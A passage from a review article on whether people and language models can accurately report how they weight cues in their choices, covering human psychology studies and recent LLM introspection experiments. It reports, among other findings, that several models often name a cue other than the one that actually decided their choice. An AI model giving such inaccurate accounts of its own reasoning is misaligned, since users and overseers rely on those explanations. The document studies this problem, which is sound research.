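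In Study 4, the researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and estimated weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty expected just 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for knowledge of the shortcuts was 36%, almost exactly right. They were pessimistic only about weights, the part of self-insight that the older literature had studied.

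Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires on introspection predicted who would do well. So people who feel they know themselves can't assume that they know their weights. As a group, though, people described their own choices better than observers who had seen the same choices.

Morris and colleagues caution that they presented the options in tables, which named every cue and made the options easy to compare. A person visiting a flat has to notice the noise before weighing it, and may find it harder to say afterwards how much it affected their decision.

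### Priorities and ratings of AI answers

The 2026 paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* examines a case in which nobody had sorted the cues into a table. In its data, 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI answer, such as being factual, safe or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The researchers asked whether people who said they valued a quality more also rewarded it more in their ratings.

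The result depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On average across the seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority gave its text feature hardly any more weight (0.08 rating points, not significantly different from zero). The researchers then measured each quality by how strongly other participants had perceived it in answers from the same model. With this measure, the average was 0.93 points. When they paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average was −0.06, so the result was not just a general liking for good models.

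Counts of numbers and capitalised words are probably a poor measure of what people mean by "factual". In Newell and Shanks's terms, the comparison failed on relevance. A researcher with only these text features could have concluded that people did not know their own priorities. The better measure also has a weakness, because it describes a model's answers in general, not the particular answer someone was rating.

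Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had not mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt got 5.6 more points out of 100, with the other measured features held constant. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but their comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This also held when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations.

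People therefore seem to know something about a cue that a list of abstract qualities leaves out. But the study can't show how well any one person knows their weights. Most people had only about six conversations, and weights estimated from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02.

### Showing people their weights

If people misdescribe their weights, a researcher could show them the estimated weights and ask again later. Judgment analysts call this kind of information *cognitive feedback*. It can cover how people use the cues, how the cues relate to the correct answer, or how well people's answers match the correct ones.

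Harries's review suggests that people benefit more from learning about the task than from learning about themselves. In a 1992 experiment by Balzer and colleagues, information about how the cues related to the correct answer greatly changed people's judgments. Adding information about their own weights did not help further. People may already have known their weights, or may not have known how to use this information.

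This experiment measured judgments, and better judgments don't imply better reports. Luckett and Hirst studied reports in 1989. They gave one group information about an official set of weights, one group the correct answers, one group both, and one group no feedback. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was between 0.76 and 0.86 in every group, and the researchers found no relationship between feedback and self-insight. However, the correlation was already high without feedback, which left little room for improvement, and none of the groups saw their own estimated weights.

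These experiments therefore provide no evidence that people describe their weights better after seeing them. This would be hard to test properly, because someone who has just read "50, 30 and 20" can repeat the figures without learning anything about how they choose. Researchers would have to give feedback on one kind of choice and then ask about another, as has since been done when training language models to report their weights.

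### What remains of the early claims

The claim that people have poor insight into their weights does not hold for repeated choices between options in a table. The evidence for insight is weaker in professional judgment. Harries cites a 1986 study by Kirwan and co-workers in which 89 doctors judged cases of rheumatoid arthritis on ten cues. The doctors' stated weights explained 39% of the variation in their judgments on average, compared with 41% for equal weights and 73% for weights fitted by regression, apparently without correction for overfitting. Equal weights did better than the stated weights for 49 of the doctors.

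People may still overstate minor cues and understate major ones. Harries compared doctors' reports with ordinary standardised weights, rather than the squared measures that had exaggerated the error in older studies, and still found that the doctors overrated some cues. Harries also tested whether the doctors had used those cues in ways that a weighted sum would miss, and found that this didn't explain the result. The high correlations in Morris and colleagues' studies aren't evidence against this bias, because reported weights can be much too similar to each other and still correlate perfectly with the estimated weights.

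People may seem to report more cues than they use because they list the cues they read. When Harries's doctors had to uncover each fact about a patient, they typically looked at six or seven of the 13, but only about four had a statistically significant effect on their decisions. Some of the other facts they read may also have influenced their decisions, but too weakly or for too few patients to be detected in 100 cases.

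The later studies don't support the claim that insight declines with experience. Morris and colleagues found no relationship between people's accuracy and their experience of choosing homes or films. In the study of AI answers, people's familiarity with language models made no detectable difference to how well their priorities matched their ratings. But unlike the stockbroker study, neither study compared professionals with beginners.

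## Ruling out common knowledge as the source of an accurate report

Suppose a model reports weights of 50 for low rent, 30 for light and 20 for quiet, and these are the weights behind its choices. The model may still know nothing about itself, because most renters care a lot about rent and anyone could have guessed similar weights without seeing it choose. An accurate report can come from at least four sources, and a high correlation between stated and estimated weights doesn't show which one produced the report.

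| Source | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Common beliefs about what matters in such choices | "Rent matters most to people" happens to be true of this judge | Ask outsiders who know nothing about the judge; for a model, draw its weights at random |
| Inference from visible past choices | The judge looks back and notices that the cheaper flat nearly always won | Show an outsider the same choices; for a model, ask in a context that contains none |
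| A stored description of oneself | The judge has long thought of itself as someone who hates noise | Change how the judge chooses without changing the description, then ask again |
| Access to the process that makes the choice | The judge can tell how much the noise level is affecting its decision | If outsiders do just as well, the accuracy gives no reason to assume access |

Researchers have no direct test for access to the process. They argue for it by ruling out the other three sources, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the controls exclude them.

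### Outsiders who had only read about the experiment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared people's reports of what influenced them with outsiders' guesses to argue that people have little or no access to how they reach their judgments. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. In another experiment, outsiders guessed which words had influenced people's answers in a word-association task. Their guesses correlated positively with what those people reported, but both correlated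 slightly negatively with the actual effects.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own responses and outsiders both answer such questions by judging how plausible a cause is. They called the beliefs behind these judgments *a priori causal theories*. A person may get one from an explicit rule, an unstated cultural assumption or a pattern they have noticed, or may invent one because the cause and the response seem alike. Many of these theories are true, so a report based on one can be accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when an influence is both noticeable and plausible, such as the rent stated in a listing.

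Similar answers from people and outsiders are not always evidence against self-knowledge. If people can tell that rent decided their choice, and outsiders correctly believe that rent usually does, both will say "rent". *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique of Nisbett and Wilson's paper, objects that relying on this similarity confounds the test. The objection is weaker when both groups make the same mistakes, as they did in these experiments, because that suggests their answers came from the same source. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out accurate reports, for example from people who were interrupted during a cognitive process or coached to pay attention to it.

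Their outsiders had only read about the experiments, so the comparison tests for common beliefs but not for inference from a person's choices. The experiments also measured the effect of one influence on a whole group, not how one person weighed several cues.

### Observers who saw every choice

Morris and colleagues gave the outsiders much more information. In Study 3A, they matched each observer with one person from the first home study. The observer saw the same pairs of homes, waited seven seconds, learned which one the person had picked and had to click the same button. After all 100 choices, the observer answered the same questions about the person's weights and shortcuts that the person had answered. Study 3B did the same with the films. The observers earned more money the more accurate they were, while the people who had made the choices had no such incentive.

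| | Study 3A, homes | Study 3B, films |
|---|---|---|
| Observers analysed | 212 | 209 |
| Average correlation between stated and estimated weights, people describing their own choices | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| The same, observers | about 0.63 | about 0.32 |

People were also 24% to 35% more likely than their observers to be right about all three shortcuts, though this difference was only just statistically significant in each study.

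The observers scored 0.63. If people had reached that score about themselves in a study without observers, researchers could have taken it for good self-insight, although a stranger could do as well. People's advantage over the observers is better evidence that they know something about themselves.

People could have that knowledge without access to the process. They may have remembered choosing real homes, or relied on a belief such as "I'd hate a small home" that no observer knew about. Morris and colleagues doubt this, partly because accuracy was unrelated to experience and partly because observers demographically similar to the person they watched did no better than others. The second check is fairly weak, since two people of the same age and income can have very different ideas about themselves.

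The observers also inferred less than the choices allowed. The researchers estimated the weights from the same 100 choices that the observers saw, and in simulations their procedure recovered the true weights almost perfectly, so the choices contained nearly all the necessary information. People may have learned more from their own choices because they had to think about each one, while the observers only watched. The studies show that people know more about their weights than another person can work out by watching, but they don't show that this knowledge came from somewhere other than their choices.

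Morris and colleagues suggest changing how participants choose in a way they could not predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and testing whether their reports change to match. Participants' old memories and beliefs about themselves would not help them report the change.

### Another model as the observer

With language models, the observer can be another model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each model to predict facts about its own answers, such as an answer's second character or whether a chosen option favoured wealth. They then trained a different model on the same number of facts about the first, so that both had the same evidence. Neither model could write out reasoning before answering.

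Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour on new tasks with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. A difference in general ability could not explain why each model was better at predicting itself. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

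Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who challenged its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. This would make sense if they worked by *self-simulation*, computing the answer internally and reading off the property, because a one-word answer is much easier to compute this way than a story.

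These are old models, but later work found a similar advantage without fine-tuning. *Me, Myself, and π* found that models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Both papers tested predictions of behaviour, not reports of how models weight their inputs.

A model can also report its weights accurately by describing what people in general prefer. Suppose model A weighs cheapness, light and quiet at 50, 30 and 20, and when asked for its weights, it says what it believes most renters care about. If the same training text shaped both its choices and this belief, the report will fit A's own weights well and fit those of another model, with weights of 20, 30 and 50, badly. A will therefore seem to know its own weights, although it has only described renters.

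Now suppose A really can report its own weights, but the observer is a closely related model with weights of 48, 32 and 20. The observer could describe A almost perfectly by describing itself, so A would seem to have no special knowledge. The choice of observer can therefore hide a real advantage, as it does here, or create a false one if the observer is very different from A. The first problem is common because many language models learn from much the same text.

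Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by measuring similarity. They compared 21 open models' judgments of grammar with the probabilities the models gave the sentences. Some of the models were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers at the start of training. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, the researchers in effect fitted this equation:

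match between A's answers and B's probabilities = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × similarity of A and B + *b*₂ × (1 if A and B are the same model, otherwise 0)

Self-knowledge would produce a positive *b*₂, meaning an advantage beyond what similarity explains. The researchers found no such advantage, although more similar models did match better. All the matches were weak, with no correlation above 0.25. They note that larger commercial models might do better.

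In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal representation of the question or another model's. The two worked about equally well on ordinary test sets, but models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide an advantage of using a model's own representation. When the models disagreed, a model's own representation gave better predictions for factual questions, though not for maths. A study of weights could likewise concentrate on kinds of choice where the models' estimated weights differ.

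### Weights that nobody could guess

Researchers can avoid much of the similarity problem by randomly setting how much weight a model should give each input, then training it to choose accordingly. These weights have no connection with the text that shaped the model's beliefs about renters. A model trained to favour high rents and dim rooms will be wrong if it reports what most people want. It also can't have learned its random weights from descriptions of itself that were already in its training data, such as a company's statement that its assistant is cautious.

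The researcher needs more than one set of random weights, because a guess can match a single set by luck. With five cues, an unrelated guess correlates above 0.8 with the true weights about one time in 20. If the researcher pools 100 sets of five weights, the correlation for unrelated guesses usually falls between −0.09 and 0.09.

The same model before it was trained on the new preferences is a good comparison for this test, because it has the same general knowledge and interprets the question in the same way. If its reports match the trained model's weights, the weights must have been guessable from the question or from how they were chosen. If the trained model's reports match much more closely, common knowledge can't explain the difference.

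This doesn't work for a model's ordinary preferences, since no version of the model has the same knowledge without the preferences. A version from before the final stages of training comes closest, but it may also be worse at following instructions, which could also lower its score.

Even in a separate context, the model could imagine making some choices and infer its weights from them. Telling it to answer immediately makes this harder, but it could still simulate choices without writing out its reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues combined random weights, an untrained baseline and separate contexts.

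### What an outsider could find out for the same cost

Researchers disagree about how much a model's report must add to what outsiders can find out to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a lenient definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Their example is a model that writes a sentence and then correctly infers from it whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

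Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that someone who reads their own temperature off a thermometer would also meet this lenient definition. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method that an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* favors this stricter definition.

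Another experiment tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. When asked whether their temperature had been high or low, they nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Other models that read the prompts and sentences judged the temperature just as accurately, but neither group did better than chance.

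The cost condition matters a good deal here because outsiders can use a model's choices to estimate how it weights its inputs. Singh and colleagues point out that a model in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment has privileged access compared with an observer who sees only one context, but not compared with one who can sample its choices. Whether the model has privileged access under the cost condition therefore depends on how many choices the outsider is allowed to sample.

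Suppose a model gives one report on how it weights five cues. With about the same amount of computation, an outsider could ask the model for one choice, which is very little evidence about five weights. A fairly accurate report would easily beat the outsider's estimate. But if the researcher averages ten reports, the outsider should get at least ten choices, and probably more, since a choice takes only one letter and a report takes many words. If the outsider can also see the answer probabilities, those choices could be more than enough to match the averaged reports. The averaged reports would then fail the test even if they were quite accurate.

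The same knowledge can therefore meet the definition or fail it, depending on how the researcher collects the reports and what the outsider can see. The definition is still useful for deciding whether to ask a model, because a report that takes more resources than an equally good estimate from choices has no practical advantage. Researchers who want to know where the report came from also need the other controls.

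### Access without self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states, not just on what anyone could infer from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own. They argue that recent experiments have not met both conditions.

In one of the experiments they criticise, a model saw example sentences with labels based on its own internal activity, then had to label new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the words, before the model had processed them together, did as well as the model or better. The labels followed properties of the sentences, so the task did not require any self-knowledge. A test of weights has the same weakness if a model can guess from a cue's name or the wording of the options how much the cue should count.

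The second condition is harder to meet. In an earlier experiment, researchers added a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected the change. Singh and colleagues added a comparison that left the internal activity unchanged but used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classed these cases as internal interference too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Even a perfect score would not rule out a simpler explanation, since a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

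Singh and colleagues call Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and accept that it controls well for guesses based on the input. But the training used in the study may also have taught the model a description of its new preferences, which the model could then recall when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too.

A user who wants to know why a model recommended a flat may not care whether it recalled a stored description of how it weighs things or monitored its decision. A stored description is good enough as long as it is accurate, but it can go out of date. Binder and colleagues tested something similar by further training GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered other questions but gave it no new facts about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour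 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Its predictions had at least partly kept up with the change, which counts against a fixed description, but the training could have updated the description along with the behaviour.

### A complete set of controls

No single comparison excludes all the alternatives, but one experiment could combine them:

1. Draw random weights, both positive and negative, for about 100 kinds of choice, and train a model on choices that follow them. None of the examples should state a weight or describe a preference.
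2. Estimate the model's weights from new choices, each in a fresh context. Use these estimates to score the reports, because the training may not have produced exactly the intended weights.
3. Ask for the weights in contexts that contain no choices, and tell the model to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Give the range of every cue.
4. Ask the untrained model the same question. Also ask a second copy that has had the same kind of training but with different random weights.
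5. Give an outsider as many of the model's choices as the reports would pay for. The outsider should be both another copy of the model and a regression, because the copy may be bad at inference.
6. Train another copy to predict the same choices, but tell it that they belong to someone else. Then ask it for that person's weights.
7. Change some of the model's weights after its first report and ask again.

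The second copy in step 4 shows whether training on choices makes a model better at guessing weights in general. If this copy describes the first model's weights as well as the first model does, the first model has shown no knowledge that the copy lacks. The copy in step 6 tests whether a model can learn to describe someone's preferences from many of their choices alone. If this copy reports that person's weights as accurately as the first model reports its own, learning from the examples is enough to explain both results.

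Step 7 is the hardest to do well. Further training is the easiest way to change how a model weights its inputs, but it may also change a stored description of those weights. A researcher could instead temporarily alter the model's internal activity so that noise counts for less, both when the model chooses and when it reports. A description stored in the parameters would stay the same, while a report based on the current process should give noise a lower weight. But the alteration might also make the model less likely to mention noise, regardless of how it affects the choices. The researcher would therefore need a comparison in which a similar alteration changes how often the model mentions noise but leaves its choices alone.

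## Tests of models on their ordinary choices

Randomly chosen weights allow a clean test, but the models people use get their preferences from ordinary training. Two studies tested whether models can describe those preferences, and their results seem to conflict. In *Worth the Weight*, recent models reported their weights at least as accurately as people did. Freedman and Toni found that models often named the wrong cue when asked what mattered most in a choice.

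### Models and people on the same task

*Worth the Weight* used the Knowledge of Weights task that Cash and Oppenheimer developed for people. The models and 436 people made the same kind of choices between homes, then reported their weights in two formats. In one experiment, GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In a later experiment, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as people or better.

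Human performance is only a moderate standard for models. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, people's stated and estimated weights for homes correlated at 0.54. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research. A model could match these correlations and still make large errors.

A model may also score higher than people on these tests without knowing itself any better, because it chooses more consistently. Cash and Oppenheimer found that people applied their preferences inconsistently from one day to the next, which makes estimated weights less reliable and harder for even an accurate report to match. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) gave eleven language models 108 hotel choices five times each. All the Claude and Gemini models gave the same answer each time they saw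 a given choice, but this was an easy test of consistency because the wording never changed.

In the human version of the task, people report their weights straight after making their choices. If the models did the same in a single context window, they could have inferred their weights from those choices, and GPT-5 may be better at this inference than GPT-4o.

A model might also score well by guessing from common knowledge about what home buyers want. GPT-4o presumably had about as much of this knowledge as the later models, so it doesn't guarantee a good score. But the later models may choose more like typical buyers, which would make the same guess more accurate for them.

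One of the human scores, the correlation of 0.54, doesn't transfer well to models because it compares people with one another, and repeated runs of one model aren't different people. If every run used the same weights, any differences between runs would be noise, and the correlation across runs would be close to zero even if every report were accurate. The log-ratio distance and the share of choices on which the two sets of weights disagree don't have this problem.

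### Naming the main cue in a single choice

Freedman and Toni asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B about individual choices, testing each model with and without reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four cues. Each option was better than the other on at least one cue. The model replied in one line with the option and the most important cue, such as "A. Safety."

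The researchers fitted a separate equation for each model, setting and subject. In each new problem, the fitted main cue was the one that contributed most to the predicted option, with each cue's contribution calculated as its coefficient times the difference between the options on that cue. The equations predicted 80.4% of choices, but the model named the fitted main cue in only 61.0% of cases.

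That 61.0% should be compared with about 80%, the highest score possible for a model that sensibly names a cue favouring its own choice. When the equation predicts the wrong option, its main cue favours the option the model rejected, so such a model can't match it.

The lower benchmark should be about 50%, not 25%, the rate for picking one of four cues at random. The two options often tie on a cue, so the chosen option is usually better on only one or two of the four. If a model knew nothing about its weights and named, at random, any cue on which its chosen option is better, it would match the equation about half the time. This is a rough calculation that assumes the researchers drew the levels evenly. The models' 61% is about a third of the way from 50% to 80%.

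The average hides large differences between models. These figures average the three subjects:

| Model | Choices predicted, without reasoning | Choices predicted, with reasoning | Named cue matched, without reasoning | Named cue matched, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
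| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

With reasoning, GPT-5-mini named the fitted cue in 78.2% of cases, where the maximum possible was about 85.5%. Without reasoning, GPT-5-nano did no better than a model that names favourable cues at random. It did worse on software, where it named the fitted cue in only 36.8% of cases.

Reasoning improved the match for three of the four models, possibly without giving them more insight into a hidden process. A model that writes "safety is much better for A" before answering can base both its choice and its stated reason on that sentence.

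Ministral's results went in the opposite direction, but the comparison is less direct because Freedman and Toni switched to a different version of the model to get reasoning. For Qwen, they turned reasoning on in the same model, and for the two GPT-5 models they raised the effort setting from minimal to low. The reasoning version of Ministral was also much harder to predict, which lowered the best score it could get. As a share of the choices the equation predicted, its matches fell only from 73% to 67%. Because the GPT-5 models were set to low effort, the study also provides little evidence about how they would do with extensive reasoning.

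### Close trade-offs and irrelevant cues

In some mismatches, the factor a model names as its main reason contributed almost as much to its choice as the top factor did. Suppose a model gives cheapness a weight of 50 and light a weight of 30, and picks a flat that is better by 0.4 on cheapness and 0.6 on light. Cheapness contributes 20 points and light 18, so a model that names light is hardly wrong, and a small error in the estimated weights could reverse the order.

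Freedman and Toni therefore sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model had chosen. The named and fitted cues differed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and in 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Part of this drop is expected, because the gap tends to be large when only one cue favours the chosen option, and a model can then find the right answer by checking which cue that is. The mismatches that remain in that quarter are harder to excuse, because one cue clearly counted most according to the equation.

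Unstable answers explain little of the mismatch. Two answers to the same problem, reordered or asked again, named the same cue 62% of the time, so the reasons were less stable than the choices. Combining the twelve answers to each problem should reduce random variation and bring the reasons closer to the equation, but the most common reason matched the fitted cue only 57% of the time, while the most common choice matched the equation's prediction 87% of the time. The models therefore seem to make systematic errors about their main cue.

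The researchers also checked whether the models would name anything on the list. When they replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named symmetry in only 0.3% of cases and border thickness in only 0.2%. The models were clearly not naming cues at random, but this is no evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone would know that a label's border has little to do with a patient's health.

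Another comparison suggests that the models' stated reasons may come from a general judgment of which differences matter for the goal. In a fresh context, the researchers asked each model to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each difference was for the goal, such as the best five-year outcome for patients. The prompt didn't ask for or mention a choice. The cue with the highest score matched the fitted cue in 61.3% of cases, almost the same rate as when the model named the reason for its own choice. For drugs, the scores matched somewhat more often than the named reasons did (63.3% against 57.4%), and for policies and software they matched slightly less often.

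A model's opinion about which difference matters therefore predicted its choice about as well as its own explanation did. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people explain their own behavior by judging which causes are plausible. The comparison can't prove that models do the same, since a model's opinions about drugs presumably affect which drug it picks. But the explanations provide no evidence of any knowledge beyond those opinions.

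### Changing the cue that the model named

When a model names safety but the fitted equation points to efficacy, the equation could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this by changing each cue and asking the model again. They tested GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen on policies and Ministral on software, all without reasoning, and found 314 cases in which the named and fitted cues differed.

| Change to the problem | Choice changed when they altered the fitted cue | Choice changed when they altered the named cue |
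|---|---|---|
| Cue removed from both options | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Cue set to "medium" for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The fitted cue made more difference under both methods, so in these disagreements the equation was usually a better guide than the model's answer. This evidence is stronger than the 61.0% because it doesn't depend on the equation being right about each case. The models' answers still had some value, since altering the cue they named changed about a third of the choices. But some of those choices would have changed anyway, because reordering or repeating a problem was often enough to change the choice.

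The pattern also held when GPT-5-mini and Qwen, again without reasoning, chose between hospital cybersecurity plans described by six cues. The equations predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen's, and the models named the fitted main cue in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases, respectively. Here the researchers took the fitted cue from the option the model had chosen, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the 61.0%. Qwen's choices were more predictable than GPT-5-mini's, but it named the main cue less often, which again shows that a model can have orderly preferences without being able to report them.

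### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A model can report its weights accurately and still misidentify what decided a particular choice. In the first table of flats, light decided the choice of B over A, although cheapness had the largest weight. A model that answered "cheapness" because it usually gives that the most weight would be wrong about that choice.

Conversely, a model that reports its weights as 90, 7 and 3 will often name the right cue, especially when only one cue favours its choice. Neither task can therefore replace the other. Freedman and Toni's test is relevant to a user who asks "Why this flat?", and the test in *Worth the Weight* to one who wants to know whether the model's priorities match their own.

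The studies also tested different models. The three that succeeded in *Worth the Weight* were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Freedman and Toni used two smaller versions of GPT-5 and two open models with 14 billion parameters. Of these four, GPT-5-mini was the best at naming its main cue, both with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 might have done better still. The choice of models could explain much of the difference between the studies' results, though nobody has run both tasks on the same model.

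The studies also used different standards. *Worth the Weight* compared models with people, who make many mistakes too. Freedman and Toni compared models with a fitted equation and had no human group. People asked to name the main cue in each of their choices might also have matched an equation in only 60% or 70% of cases. The results are compatible, because a model can describe its general priorities about as well as a person and still give an unreliable reason for a single choice.

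### Reasons given to travellers

In a test closer to ordinary use, Baig and colleagues had twelve models recommend one of five hotels to a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. The hotels varied on seven cues, including guest rating, price, number of reviews and whether the hotel belonged to a chain. Each model made 3,024 recommendations and explained each choice afterwards in one or two sentences.

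The researchers measured a cue's effect by how much it changed the probability of a recommendation, then turned the effects into shares, much as conjoint analysis does. Averaged over the models, guest rating had a share of 35.7%, price 33.8%, eco-certification 13.1%, number of reviews 9.4% and chain membership 2.0%. They then counted how often each cue appeared in each model's reasons.

In all twelve models, the cues mentioned more often tended to matter more. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only eight items, seven cues and the hotel's place in the list. With eight items, a single correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Models with similar beliefs about hotels also don't provide twelve independent confirmations. A model could get a fairly high correlation using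 only the information that travellers care about ratings and prices.

Writing the reason before the choice changed each cue's effect by at most 0.8 percentage points. So the choices don't seem to depend much on whether the model explains itself first, at least when the explanation is this short.

### Do models make the human errors?

In the hotel study, one model may have overstated a minor cue, one of the errors psychologists reported in experts. It mentioned chain membership in 55% of its reasons, although the cue's average share of importance was 2.0%. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which was several times as important as chain membership.

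But Baig and colleagues compared one model's reasons with an average over twelve models, and chain membership may have affected that model's choices more than the others'. The average also combines different travellers. Belonging to a chain made a hotel less attractive for the couple, by the equivalent of $16.50 a night, and made no detectable difference for the business traveller. A model that favoured chains for one traveller and independent hotels for another could have an average effect near zero even though it used the cue for both. A model may also mention that a hotel is part of a chain because the traveller would want to know, even if this didn't affect its choice.

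Models also sometimes credit cues that could not have affected a choice, much as experts tend to claim more cues than they use. In Freedman and Toni's scoring task, two options often had the same level on a cue, so that cue could not favour either one. GPT-5-mini and Qwen without reasoning, and the reasoning version of Ministral, still gave about 88% of these tied cues a score above zero. The scores for tied cues averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for cues that differed. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen gave a score above zero to fewer than 0.5% of tied cues.

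The models that scored tied cues seem to have rated each cue's importance in general, although the prompt was about the difference between two options. People make a similar error when they rate a cue's importance without considering its range. The models' error may therefore lie in how they interpret the question. Reasoning almost eliminated it in GPT-5-mini and Qwen, perhaps because they could compare the options first, but the reasoning version of Ministral still made it. The error isn't direct evidence that models overstate how many cues they use, because the prompt wasn't about their own choices.

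Neither study can show whether models understate their major cues, because counting mentions or naming one main cue doesn't give the model's estimate of each weight. The reports in *Worth the Weight* suit this question better because they give a number for every cue. Researchers could compare how evenly the models and the people spread their stated weights, relative to the weights estimated from their choices.

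### Which generations the tests cover

Other researchers have estimated how models weight their inputs without asking the models to report the weights. Reusens and colleagues did this for models acting as travel assistants. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a weighted sum of candidates' characteristics explained 90% of the variation in the scores Gemini 2.0 gave the candidates.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, weighted their inputs when deciding 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial. They compared these weights with weights fitted to the court's own decisions. Similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions and −1 means opposite ones. These scores measure agreement with the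 court, not whether a model knows its own weights.

Weller and Barkett also told the models how their weights differed from the court's and asked them to correct themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity rose by 0.76, but Grok's, which had been among the highest, fell by 0.35. In a second test, on loan applications, Grok received the same kind of feedback, including that it had approved fewer applicants than the bank. Its approval rate then rose from 37.5% to 99.5%. Grok did not adjust its decisions sensibly even when given accurate information about them. The experiment didn't test whether such feedback would improve a model's reports.

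| Study | Most recent models | What the models reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Worth the Weight* | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | A weight for every cue |
| Freedman and Toni | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B | The main cue in each choice; scores for each difference |
| Baig and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | A short reason for each choice |
| Weller and Barkett | GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast | No weights |

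Plunkett and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about preferences that nobody had trained into them. The direct comparisons of stated and estimated weights therefore include no models released after 2025. The 2026 models in the hotel study gave reasons but no weights, and none of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026. GPT-4o did worse than people but its successors did not, so results for one generation are a poor guide to the next. Researchers who have already estimated a model's weights could repeat the test with little extra work by asking the same model for its weights in a fresh context.

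## Tests with preferences set by fine-tuning

A model that says safety decided its choice of drug may only be giving its opinion of drugs, which also shapes the choice. Researchers can separate self-knowledge from opinion by fine-tuning a model to have preferences unrelated to its opinions. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic decisions that were never described as risky. The models could then say that they favoured risk. But a model has a fair chance of guessing the direction of a single trait such as risk-taking. Plunkett and colleagues adapted the method to 500 preferences, each with a direction and a size.

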